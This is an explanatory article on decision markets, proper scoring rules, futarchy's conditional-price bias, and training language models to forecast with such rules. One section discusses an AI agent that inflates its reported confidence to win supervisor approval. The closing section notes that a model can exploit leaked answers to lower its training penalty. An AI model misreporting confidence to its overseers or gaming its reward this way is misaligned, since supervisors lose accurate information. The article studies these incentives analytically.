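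The market departed from the theory in other ways. Spending ten tokens moved a price only from 0.50 to about 0.55, so a trader with 100 tokens couldn't correct many of the 41 prices. Traders had to choose the shares that seemed the best value, and those who disliked risk had a reason to avoid studies priced in the middle, where a correct share would usually pay nothing. The token limit also prevented anyone from buying enough shares to ruin the organisers. Traders weren't paid until the last replication was finished, in October 2023.

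| Group | Studies replicated | Average forecast | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 of 12 | 86.6% | 10 (83%) |
| Drawn at random | 2 of 17 | Not reported separately | 0 |
| Lowest prices | 12 of 12 | 29.6% | 4 (33%) |

Studies with high market prices replicated more often than those with low prices. With only 12 studies in each group, the evidence is moderate (p = 0.036), and Holzmeister and colleagues call it suggestive. A simple, unpaid survey of the same people before trading did almost as well. Its average forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with the results, compared with 0.51 for the market prices. The average Brier penalty was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

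The experiment therefore shows that researchers can run a decision market with full support and correct weights, but not that the weights made anybody more honest. Testing whether they did would have required a second group trading under the same selection rule without the weights.

The two randomly chosen studies also show how weighting increases variance. Each counts as 8.5 studies because together they represent the 17 in the middle group. Neither replicated, so the weighted estimate of the replication rate for all 41 studies is 14/41, or 34 per cent, compared with 54 per cent among the 26 studies tested. If one of the two had replicated, the estimate would have been 55 per cent, and if both had, it would have been 76 per cent.

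## Can a decision maker get honest advice without randomizing?

Most companies would rather always take the best action than choose partly at random. The impossibility theorems show that a company cannot do so if it wants a strict incentive for honesty about every action and can check forecasts only against the outcome of the action it takes. Dropping either condition makes other payments possible, but each has its own drawbacks.

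### Paying extra for success

Othman and Sandholm, who proved the original impossibility theorem, also defined a weaker standard that a lone forecaster can meet. Chen and colleagues explain that a payment is quasi-strictly proper if the forecaster does best by getting the most promising action chosen and honestly reporting its chance of success, though the forecasts for the other actions may be false.

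Suppose the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast. If p is the forecast for that action, it pays 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. This is the Brier score with an extra point for success. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects

q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²,

so an honest report earns q² on average. The forecaster with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.25, who gained by steering the decision maker to the worse action under the logarithmic rule, now expects 0.25 from honesty and at most 0.0625 from steering.

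An honest forecaster's expected score is g(q), where g is the convex function that defines the scoring rule. The extra point changes g(q) from q² − q, which is higher for actions with more predictable outcomes, to q², which increases as q goes from 0 to 1. The forecaster then prefers the same actions as the decision maker.

The decision maker learns little about the actions it rejects. If the company chooses wind on a forecast of 0.4, it can infer that the forecaster thinks solar is no better, but the forecast for solar could be any number below 0.4. That matters if the wind project then fails to get planning permission.

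The method also fails in a market, because subtracting the previous forecast's score cancels the extra point.

### Paying for a recommendation

A company that only wants to know what to do doesn't need a table of forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one forecaster to recommend an action and paying them a percentage of the profit. The company can then follow the recommendation every time, because the forecaster earns most when the company does.

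Paying a forecaster based on the outcome works only if the payment tracks what the decision maker wants. Suppose a safe project earns $1 million for certain, while a risky one has a 30 per cent chance of earning $4 million and otherwise earns nothing. A forecaster with a 1 per cent share expects $10,000 from the safe project and $12,000 from the risky one, and so recommends the risky one. But a company that needs $1 million to repay a loan would prefer the safe project. It should instead pay the forecaster a fixed sum, say $10,000, if the project earns at least $1 million. The forecaster would then expect $10,000 from the safe project and $3,000 from the risky one.

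Chen and colleagues work out exactly which preferences allow such a payment, which they call a recommendation rule. The preferences must have a convex weak utility representation and meet a technical condition on slopes. Such a representation gives every probability distribution over outcomes a number, with higher numbers for preferred distributions, and the number for a mixture is never above the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Anyone who maximizes an expected value qualifies, since the number for a mixture equals that average.

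Suppose a council has one grant for two equally deserving towns and would rather toss a coin than choose either. No payment rule can make a forecaster strictly prefer the coin toss. Under any such rule, the forecaster's best expected payment is a convex function of the outcome distribution, so they never expect more from the coin toss than from whichever town's selection gives them the higher expected payment.

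The decision maker constructs a recommendation rule by using the function that represents its preferences as g in the general form of a proper scoring rule. An honest forecaster's expected score is then g evaluated at the outcome distribution that its recommended action produces, so it recommends the action the decision maker would choose with the same information. If g is strictly convex, the forecaster also has a strict incentive to predict the outcome honestly.

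### Why other details can't earn a reward

If a project can only succeed or fail, the chance of success describes the whole distribution of outcomes. With more than two possible outcomes, a company might also want to know how risky the project is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from extreme cases, the company can't pay for honest reports of risk without undermining the expert's incentive to recommend the best project. A payment that preserves this incentive can give the expert a strict reason to be honest about only one feature of the recommended project's outcome, its expected value to the company. The payment can also reward predictions of any private evidence the company sees before choosing.

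Paying a forecaster for the accuracy of a full forecast can lead them to recommend a predictable action over a better one. Suppose project A earns either nothing or $10 million, with equal probability, while project B earns $4.9 million for certain. A forecaster with a 1 per cent share of the profit expects $50,000 from A and $49,000 from B. The company also pays $10,000 times the quadratic score for predicting the profit. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the forecaster expects a total of $55,000 from A and $59,000 from B, and recommends B even though A has the higher expected profit.

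Cutting the bonus to $1,000 times the score fixes this example but not the general problem. If B earned $4.99 million, the forecaster would expect $50,900 from B and $50,500 from A, and would again recommend the worse project. To prevent this for every possible pair of projects, the payment rule must give an honest forecaster the same expected payment for any two distributions with the same expected profit. The function g is then flat across those distributions, so, as with any straight stretch in g, a forecaster can report one in place of another without lowering their expected payment.

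Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment that works amounts to selling the forecaster shares in the project at rising prices. For example, under the payment with an extra point for success, reporting p is the same as buying 2p shares for a total of p² points, where each share is worth one point if the project succeeds. The price of the next share starts at zero and reaches 0.5 after one whole share. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 0.5 buys one share for 0.25 points and expects it to pay 0.5, for an expected profit of 0.25, as before. The decision maker can infer the expected value from the number of shares bought, and owning the shares gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action.

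The forecaster must never be able to bet on the project's failure by selling shares short, because they could then profit by recommending a bad action. But ordinary prediction markets depend on people being able to bet either way.

Shares can also motivate several forecasters, but much of the money then goes to people who contribute nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when any forecaster might know something, a strictly proper payment must give a positive expected reward even to those whose information is useless, which a market scoring rule doesn't have to do. The payment also can't be larger because a report changed the decision. The company can still offer more shares to people it expects to have valuable information, as long as it does so before it knows their reports.

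### Setting forecasters against each other

Paying a share of the result requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome in advance. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries to avoid this by having at least two forecasters compete. Each one gives a forecast for every action, and the decision maker takes the action with the most attractive forecast. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives their own score for that action minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero.

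A lone forecaster may prefer an action with a predictable outcome because it raises their score. In this competition, such an action raises everyone's expected score equally, so the gain cancels. For example, suppose two forecasters both know that one action has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance. Under the Brier rule, one of them might try three strategies.

| Strategy | Action taken | Expected payment |
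|---|---|---|
| Understate the better action at 0.1 while the other is honest | Better | −0.16 |
| Overstate the worse action at 0.6 while the other is honest | Worse | −0.1225 |
| Be honest while the other understates the better action at 0.1 | Better | 0.16 |

The last row shows why the two forecasters can't both settle on the same lie about the better action. If both said 0.1, the decision maker would take the worse action and each would earn zero, but either could then gain 0.16 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the scheme is quasi-strictly proper, and that symmetric payments, which treat all outcomes alike, must be zero-sum to have this property. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply here because it rules out symmetric payments with this property only for a single forecaster.

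Forecasts for rejected actions may be false, as in the other quasi-strict scheme. Hudson shows that a decision maker can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every action it has some chance of taking, while giving no chance to actions that look unacceptable. Another version stays deterministic by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory, everyone is then honest about every action and the decision maker chooses the best one, but a slight error in one report is enough to make the choice almost arbitrary.

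The proofs make the very strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters agree that action A has a 0.6 chance of success. The first knows that B's chance is 0.55, but the second believes it is 0.3. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes A and neither earns anything. If the first instead reports 0.61 for B, the decision maker takes B and the first expects to earn 0.0589 points, the same as a trader in a decision market would earn from that lie. The competition removes the incentive to manipulate only when the forecasters have nothing to learn from each other, but a decision maker usually consults several people because they know different things.

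Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The training method allowed the networks to improve their scores by influencing a simulated decision maker. Networks trained on ordinary scores became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, overall accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving. This is encouraging, but the competing forecasts came from the same network, so it is weak evidence about rivals with different information. The simulated decision maker also chose at random, favouring actions that looked better, so the experiment didn't test the deterministic rule in the main theorem.

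### Forecasting someone else's evidence

A rejected action has no outcome to observe, but the decision maker may have other evidence about it. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict that evidence. The decision maker has a private signal about an action and keeps it secret while the forecasters take turns predicting it. The decision maker then scores the forecasts against the signal, works out what they imply about each action, and takes the one that looks best.

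For example, suppose a product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each person has a test result that is right two times in three. A forecaster whose result is good believes the product has a 2/3 chance of success. The chance that the decision maker's result is also good is

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 5/9,

so the forecaster should report 5/9. The decision maker can convert this back to 2/3, since in this example the chance of success is three times the report minus one. If its own result turns out to be bad, the two results cancel and it is back at 1/2.

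Wang and Pfeiffer's decision maker has a signal about only one action, so it can score only the forecasts for that action. It has this signal before anyone makes a forecast, so no report can affect whether a question resolves. This works like a lottery over questions, as long as the forecasters don't know which action the signal is about.

The incentives are weaker than they would be with a real outcome. In the example, a chance of success anywhere from 0 to 1 corresponds to a report between 1/3 and 2/3, so any error shrinks to a third of its size and the Brier penalty to a ninth. The decision maker can offset this by paying nine times as much per point. More seriously, the scheme rewards only information that helps predict the decision maker's signal. The model assumes that everyone's signals are equally accurate and are independent given the truth. A forecaster who knows of a defect that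 the test can't detect would earn nothing by revealing it.

If the decision maker has no signal, it can give one person a share of the profit in return for their signal, and have everyone else predict that signal. Wang and Pfeiffer also describe a version in which two people report their signals and earn a reward for agreeing, minus a penalty based on how often they would have agreed by chance in earlier tasks. Both versions fail if the people who supply the signals collude with the forecasters. In simulations of the original version, learning algorithms performed almost as well as a calculation that used all the information at once. The simulations show that algorithms can learn to use the scheme, but they didn't test whether people would collude.

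### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, go further and use the market's own final forecast in place of the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report once. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k traders receive a flat fee. A trader before them who moved the forecast from p₀ to p₁ receives

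f · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − f) · ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)],

where f is the final forecast. This is the average logarithmic score that the trader would receive if the event happened with probability f. Someone who moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if it ends at 0.8 and loses 0.26 if it ends at 0.3.

Scoring each trader against the next one would not work. The next trader may believe an exaggerated report and move their own forecast towards certainty, where two forecasts that agree score better. One trader's report has little effect on the final forecast if enough independent information arrives in between. If every trader has a clue that is right two times in three, k = 6 is enough by the paper's formula. A sponsor who wants to score about 20 traders would close the market with probability 1/26 after each report. Each trader would have about a 79 per cent chance of being scored, whatever they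 reported.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each trader's best strategy if they expect the others to be honest. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior beliefs, and know this about each other.
- Different clues lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones saw.
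- The clues are independent once the true answer is given.
- No clue is extremely strong or close to worthless.

Since no payment depends on an outcome, a company could run one such market for each action and always choose the action with the best forecast. But nothing outside the markets would correct a shared mistake. If everyone copies the opening forecast, nobody earns anything because nobody improves on it, so the traders would be better off being honest. An equilibrium in which everyone swaps yes and no is harder to rule out. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible, and it would require traders to coordinate on a strange convention.

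A more realistic danger is that traders all rely on the same bad source, so their clues are not independent. Suppose a false news report has pushed the forecast to 0.9, and one trader knows the true probability is 0.1. In an ordinary logarithmic market, this trader would earn an average of 1.76 points by moving the forecast to 0.1. In a self-resolving market, the trader would lose 1.76 points on the same move if later traders still believed the report and moved the forecast back to 0.9. A trader who expects to be disbelieved should therefore keep quiet, even though they have the information the sponsor most needs.

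A sponsor that has trusted experts can reduce this risk by having them trade last. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests with real traders to future work and describe earlier experiments with this kind of payment as having mixed results.

### Forecasters who care what happens

All these methods assume that forecasters care only about their payments. Boutilier considers a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

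Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.4, uses the park otherwise, and pays the forecaster by the Brier rule at $100 per point. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and will get $50 from the hall's owner if the mayor rents it. Reporting just over 0.4 costs the forecaster about $1 on average, so the forecaster will lie. Boutilier's compensation rule would pay the forecaster an extra $50 whenever the mayor chooses the park. The forecaster then gets the $50 either way and has no reason to prefer the hall.

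If the benefit is really $60, the forecaster still gains $10 by getting the hall chosen, and will lie whenever lying costs less than $10. That happens when the forecaster's belief is between about 0.08 and 0.4. Raising the stakes to $1,000 per Brier point narrows the range to between 0.3 and 0.4. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind on how far a forecaster will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose. The penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

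Everyone can see whether it rained, no matter where the mayor held the ceremony, so a compensation rule deals only with the forecaster's stake in the mayor's decision. A company choosing between solar and wind would still need a way to deal with the missing outcome of the option it rejected.

In the May 2026 preprint *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues study an AI agent with a stake of this kind. The agent proposes an action and states how confident it is of success, and a supervisor approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough. The agent's reward depends partly on how accurate its stated confidence is and partly on getting approval. Their main theorem is that if some of the most useful actions have too low a chance of success to qualify, the agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and get approval.

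This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because an honest report below the threshold doesn't get approved. It also depends on requiring honesty about each task separately. Otherwise, an agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time could report 0.85 for every task. It would pass an ordinary calibration test and always clear a threshold of 0.8, but the supervisor wouldn't learn which tasks were risky.

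Suppose a supervisor approves an action only if the agent reports at least a 0.8 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.01 Brier points to the agent. An agent that believes the chance is 0.75 expects to lose only 0.0025 points by claiming 0.8, so it will exaggerate, as will any agent that believes the chance is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the supervisor raises the threshold to 0.9, only agents that believe the chance is at least 0.8 will claim 0.9 or more. The supervisor then approves exactly the right actions, even though some of the reports are false. This works if approval is worth the same on every task and no more than 0.04 points. If it is worth more, some agents that believe the chance is below 0.8 will get approval even with a threshold of 1.

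Lovén and colleagues also argue that randomizing, the remedy used in decision markets, isn't available when the agent has a stake that the supervisor doesn't pay. They argue this in their discussion of earlier work and don't state it as a theorem. Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken does leave an outside stake unchanged, as it did for the trader who sold solar panels. But their model lets the supervisor choose only an approval rule, not an extra payment. A supervisor who knew the stake and could charge for approval could cancel it, as the mayor did. One of the paper's suggestions is to have a separate model, with no reward for approval, report the chance of success. This removes the stake without anyone having to measure it, but the separate model needs to know as much as the agent does.

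The table compares the methods that don't require the decision maker to randomize.

| Method | What the decision maker can learn | Number of forecasters | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra payment for success | The best action and its chance of success | One | Forecaster has no outside stake |
| Share of the result | The best action and, with rising share prices, its expected value | One, or several who all hold shares | Decision maker can value every outcome in advance |
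| Zero-sum competition | The best action and a full forecast of its outcome | Two or more | All of them know the true probabilities |
| Proxy forecasting | What the forecasters' signals imply about each action | Several, plus a source for the proxy | Signals are independent given the truth, and nobody colludes |
| Self-resolving market | A combined forecast for each action | Many, in sequence | Shared prior, independent clues, and traders who expect honesty |
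| Compensation rule | The chance of an event that the decision doesn't affect | One | Decision maker knows the forecaster's stake |

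## Do conditional prices say what an action would cause?

Prices in a decision market can mislead people about an action's effect even if every trader is honest and nobody can influence the decision. A market that pays only if a company takes an action gives the chance of success given that the company took it. That chance reflects both the action's effect and whatever the company's choice reveals about the circumstances.

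### A launch that happens only in good conditions

Suppose business conditions are good or bad with equal probability. A product launch succeeds 80 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad ones. The board can see the conditions and launches only when they are good. The traders can't see them, but they know how the board decides.

Bets on the launch pay out only in good conditions, so the right price is 0.80. If the board launched whatever the conditions, the chance of success would be

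0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The price is harmless as long as the board launches only in good conditions. But suppose a launch is worth its cost only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of success, and the shareholders demand a launch every year because the price is 0.80. Half the launches would then be in bad conditions, and the policy would lose money. The board, like the inspector who followed up tips about restaurant kitchens, knows something that the forecasters don't.

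Statisticians write the first quantity as P(success | launch) and the second as P(success | do(launch)), where "do" means someone imposes the launch from outside. The decision-market theorems avoid the difference by assuming each action's probability depends only on the forecasts. A lottery then picks the action, so the choice reveals nothing about the conditions beyond what the forecasts already do. That assumption doesn't hold for this board, which looks at the conditions themselves when it decides.

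### Two ways to get 0.55

The company can toss a coin to decide whether to launch in a randomly chosen 5 per cent of cases. If bets pay only on launches decided by coin toss, their price should be 0.55, because a toss is as likely to lead to a launch in bad conditions as in good ones. If bets also pay on launches the board chose, the coin tosses barely change the price, because launches in good conditions still far outnumber those in bad conditions.

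Weighting also works if the board's own choices are partly random. Suppose it launches 90 per cent of the time in good conditions and 10 per cent of the time in bad ones. The company can divide each score by 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the conditions, so that good and bad conditions count equally. Dividing by the overall 50 per cent chance of a launch would leave the imbalance in place, because it scales every score by the same amount. The company therefore needs to know how likely the board was to launch given everything the board knew, and few boards could state that figure. If the board never launches in bad conditions, weighting can't make up for the missing launches.

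| How the board decides | Which bets pay | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Launches only in good conditions | All launches | 0.80 |
| The same, but a coin decides 5% of cases | All launches | 0.79 |
| The same, but a coin decides 5% of cases | Only launches the coin decided | 0.55 |
| Launches in 90% of good and 10% of bad conditions | All launches | 0.75 |
| Launches in 90% of good and 10% of bad conditions | All launches, with scores divided by 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.55 |

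### Dynomight's coins

Most of the debate about this problem concerns futarchy, Hanson's proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and conditional markets determine the policies. In *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a talk, Hanson already listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. In the 2025 post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight says that Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) was the first fully general statement of the problem they knew of.

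Dynomight imagines Tesla's board using conditional markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but they have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, that would suggest the rumour was true and that she might damage Tesla next. The share price conditional on firing him could therefore be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even though firing him would raise the share price.

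If the prices alone made the decision, the chair's motives wouldn't matter. Dynomight uses two coins to argue that even then, the prices might not show what each action would cause. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. If other traders might discover which kind of coin B is, a contract on B is worth more than one on A. If they found that B always lands heads, its price would rise and it would be flipped, but if they found that it always lands tails, bets on it would be refunded.

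Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, and arranged to reveal what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed B to 90 per cent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. This is good evidence that traders price in information they expect to arrive later. It doesn't show that the market would choose the wrong coin, because everyone knew what B was before the market closed.

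Dynomight's next version removes that protection. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser settles the market immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B, so either is equally likely to happen first. If B has the higher price, the organiser flips it if the market settles first, or if the reveal comes first and B always lands heads. A contract on B is therefore worth

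0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

B trades above A, and if the market settles first, the organiser flips the worse coin. The loss is only one percentage point here, but it could be much larger. If B had only a 45 per cent chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at about 0.62, above A.

### Does the last trader correct the price?

In the comments on Dynomight's post, So8res argues that the bias disappears where it matters. A high price is evidence that somebody has discovered something only if you didn't cause it yourself. A trader who accidentally pushes a poor coin's price high enough to get it flipped, with five minutes until the market closes, should sell. So anyone whose trade gives an option the highest price should believe that the option belongs there.

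Dynomight accepts this for a trader who knows they will be the last to bid, but it fails when information can still arrive before the decision. In the version with random settlement, suppose B is priced at 0.59 and a trader with no special knowledge buys a contract at 0.61, which puts B in the lead. If the market settles first, the trader loses 0.02 on average. If the reveal comes first, the trader has a 59 per cent chance of gaining 0.39 and otherwise gets a refund. The average profit across both cases is about 0.105, so the trader can expect to make money by putting the worse coin in the lead.

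Dynomight also proves that if the organiser refunds every bet when the final price is below a cutoff, no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs. The proof works like the earlier one about actions with no chance of being taken, so the organiser can again avoid the problem by using a lottery that sometimes selects the low-priced action.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices, and blames this on information that arrives after the price is set but before the decision is made. He recommends letting people with the decision maker's information trade, and announcing the time of the decision just before it happens.

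Both remedies can work in the launch example. If a director who knows the conditions trades before the market closes, the price moves to 0.80 in good conditions and 0.30 in bad ones, and either price is correct for the board's decision. The board could get the same result by announcing the conditions. But the traders must learn everything that affects both the board's decision and the launch's success. A director who trades may also profit by steering the decision.

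Deciding as soon as prices settle works if nobody learns anything between the settling and the decision. When the right moment to decide is uncertain, Hanson suggests opening markets just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, flipping B immediately would be worth 0.59 and flipping A 0.60. If waiting has no downside and the truth about B is sure to come out, waiting is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.84, so it would correctly have the highest price.

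In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson shows that the bias can reverse the ranking of two options, but argues that this is rare. In a simple example like his, a company's shares will be worth 100 if the board fires the chief executive and either 60 or 130, with equal probability, if it keeps him. Only the board knows which, and it chooses the option with the higher value. The conditional prices are 130 for keeping him and 100 for firing him, yet someone without the board's knowledge should fire him, because keeping him is worth only 95 on average. Hanson deliberately chose a worst case for his own example, and he uses a range of other correlations to illustrate that reversals are rare. His diagrams can't show how often real decisions resemble the worst case, which is an empirical question.

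Hanson also suggests a cheaper lottery that randomly rejects about 5 per cent of the changes the organisation would otherwise accept. In the launch example, this would cancel some launches in good conditions. Bets on those cancellations would show how the company does in good conditions without a launch, which allows a fair comparison with the launches that go ahead. These bets would have to pay only on random cancellations, because about 95 per cent of decisions not to launch would still occur in bad conditions. The price conditional on a launch would stay at 0.80, and he acknowledges that this price can still be biased.

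### Can a market create the bias by itself?

Hanson's remedies assume that the trouble comes from information outside the prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that traders' beliefs about each other can cause it on their own. In its example, a proposal calls for building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. The bull is a waste of money, but traders think a market would approve it only if the economy were strong. Approval would then be a sign of a strong economy, and the market may approve the bull for that reason.

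Suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 0 in bad times, both equally likely, and that the bull lowers it by 10. If the market approves the bull 80 per cent of the time in good times and 20 per cent in bad times, average welfare is 70 after an approval and 20 after a rejection. Honest traders will price the two options at 70 and 20, so the market will favour the bull even though it lowers welfare. The market can reject a useful bailout for the same reason if traders take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

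The post's arithmetic is right, but its model assumes a link between approval and the economy without proving that rational traders would create one. Suppose traders have shared all their information and expect welfare of 50 without the bull and 40 with it, but the price for rejection is stuck at 20. The last trader can buy rejection shares until their price reaches 41. This changes the decision but not the economy, so shares bought for at most 41 are worth 50. The bias can last if each trader suspects that others have bad news they haven't revealed. The post is therefore most convincing when information is scattered and the market closes before prices can reflect it, but it doesn't show that this is the usual result.

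The post also rejects lotteries. It correctly argues that deciding 5 per cent of cases by coin toss barely changes ordinary conditional prices. It then claims that even if bets pay only when the coin decides, prices will become biased again once someone uses them to make the other decisions. This doesn't follow, because those bets give traders no reason to care how the board makes its other choices.

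Its remaining objection is that a bad contractor could profit by inflating its own price. Suppose a coin decides 1 per cent of cases, bets pay only in those cases, and in the other cases officials give the contract to the firm with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. A bad contractor that inflates its price has a 79 per cent chance of winning the contract this way, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its bets. It could risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect a profit. An honest trader who bets against it would tie up money for a 0.5 per cent chance of being paid.

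Multiplying the payments by 200 would cancel that advantage, and the contractor could then afford to risk only about 0.8 times the contract's value at the original scale. A discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* considers a similar plan with thousandfold payouts. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) A sponsor with a thousand markets could limit the cost of such payouts by drawing one market at random to pay out. Deciding by lottery also works only for actions that someone can carry out on demand. For example, a company can toss a coin to decide whether to launch a product, but it can't use a coin to decide whether the product will be popular.

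### Evidence from real markets

The Manifold newsletter compares the coin market to gerrymandering, an abuse that careful design can limit. It argues that the example depends on exactly known odds, a scheduled disclosure and a decision that follows the prices automatically. The first two conditions aren't necessary, since traders only have to think that useful information may arrive before the decision.

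The newsletter also describes a rock-paper-scissors match between the Manifold user Tumbles and the site's traders. Tumbles locked in each move before the traders bet on which reply would give them the best chance of winning the match. They won 4–3. Random moves would win half of such matches, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

Ford's internal markets in the mid-2000s let traders bet on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. The LessWrong post quotes research by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who found that low and middling prices were much too high. The post suggests that this was decision selection bias, because traders may have assumed that Ford would test only promising features. That bias should leave prices accurate for the features Ford did test, but the tested features that traded below their opening price never reached the required level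 of interest. Ford also told the researchers that customers never saw some of the features, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

Some blockchain organisations now use conditional markets for real decisions. Butter's slides *Futarchy today* (2024) give MetaDAO as an example of choosing proposals by their expected effect on the price of a digital token. They list Uniswap and Optimism as examples of markets based on other measures in early 2025, and cite confounding as one reason to avoid token prices. The LessWrong post concedes that futarchy may suit such organisations, because confidence itself can raise a token's value. However, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the price conditional on approval without adding matching value, and concludes that these markets still need human reviewers.

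No one appears to have studied yet whether organisations that use these markets make better decisions. Their records of approved proposals can't answer this alone, because they show only how proposals did when they were approved. To learn what approval causes, an organisation would have to decide some proposals by lottery and compare the results with the prices.

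## How are forecasting models trained on questions that resolve later?

The proper scoring rules used to pay traders can also be used to train language models. Once the outcomes are known, developers score the model's forecasts and adjust the model to make forecasts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, these adjustments should move the model's forecasts towards the probabilities its evidence supports.

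### The training loop

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version of the method in *Future-as-Label*. They choose a cutoff date, gather news articles published by then, and use only those articles to generate a yes-or-no question about a later event. The model being trained receives the question and dated evidence, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a probability. A second language model, which can read later news, determines the outcome. This second model has no access to the forecast and isn't changed by training. The logarithmic rule then scores the forecast against the outcome.

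For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, includes the question of whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model could read articles published up to the cutoff of 15 January, and the answer came from later articles.

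Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model. Both papers use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model answer the same question several times. The answers differ because the model's output is partly random. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. This affects the written reasoning as well as the final number, so ways of reasoning that tend to produce good forecasts become more common.

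Suppose a model gives four answers to one question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the outcome is yes, the rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, so the algorithm favours 0.8 and 0.9, with the most credit going to 0.9. If the outcome is no, it favours 0.6 and 0.7, with the most credit going to 0.6. The honest forecast does best only on average over many questions. If 70 per cent of similar questions resolve yes, a forecast of 0.7 scores an average of 0.015 above the group's mean, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 score 0.005 above it, and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.025 below it.

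Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 500 later questions made in the same way and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across ten bands of forecasts, between the forecasts in each band and how often the events happened. Lower numbers are better throughout.

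| Model | Brier penalty, generated questions | Calibration error | Brier penalty, Metaculus | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained on forecasts | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

The trained model did better than a model seven times its size, and the improvement carried over to questions from another source. But the original model was barely better than answering 0.5 to every question, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25.

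### Why the questions come from the past

Training a model on past events avoids the wait of days or weeks for each score that live questions would require, because the developers already have every answer. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report training a model on seven months of events in about 62 hours. The model's forecasts also can't change the outcomes during training, since the events have already happened.

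A past event is a fair substitute for a future one only if the model has no more information than a forecaster could have had on the cutoff date. Ye and colleagues state this as two conditions. The evidence the model finds must contain no information about the outcome beyond what was in the dated archive, and the forecast must contain none beyond what was in that evidence. A misdated article can break the first condition, and the second fails if the model learned the outcome during its original training.

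Leaked information doesn't make the scoring rule improper, but it changes which forecast is best. If the evidence reveals the answer, the best forecast is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the legitimate evidence supports 0.7 on every question, but one input in ten contains the answer. A model that learns to find these answers lowers its average Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.189 without becoming any better at forecasting. On events that haven't happened yet, its penalty will go back to 0.21, and it could rise higher if the model has learned to treat vague hints as answers.

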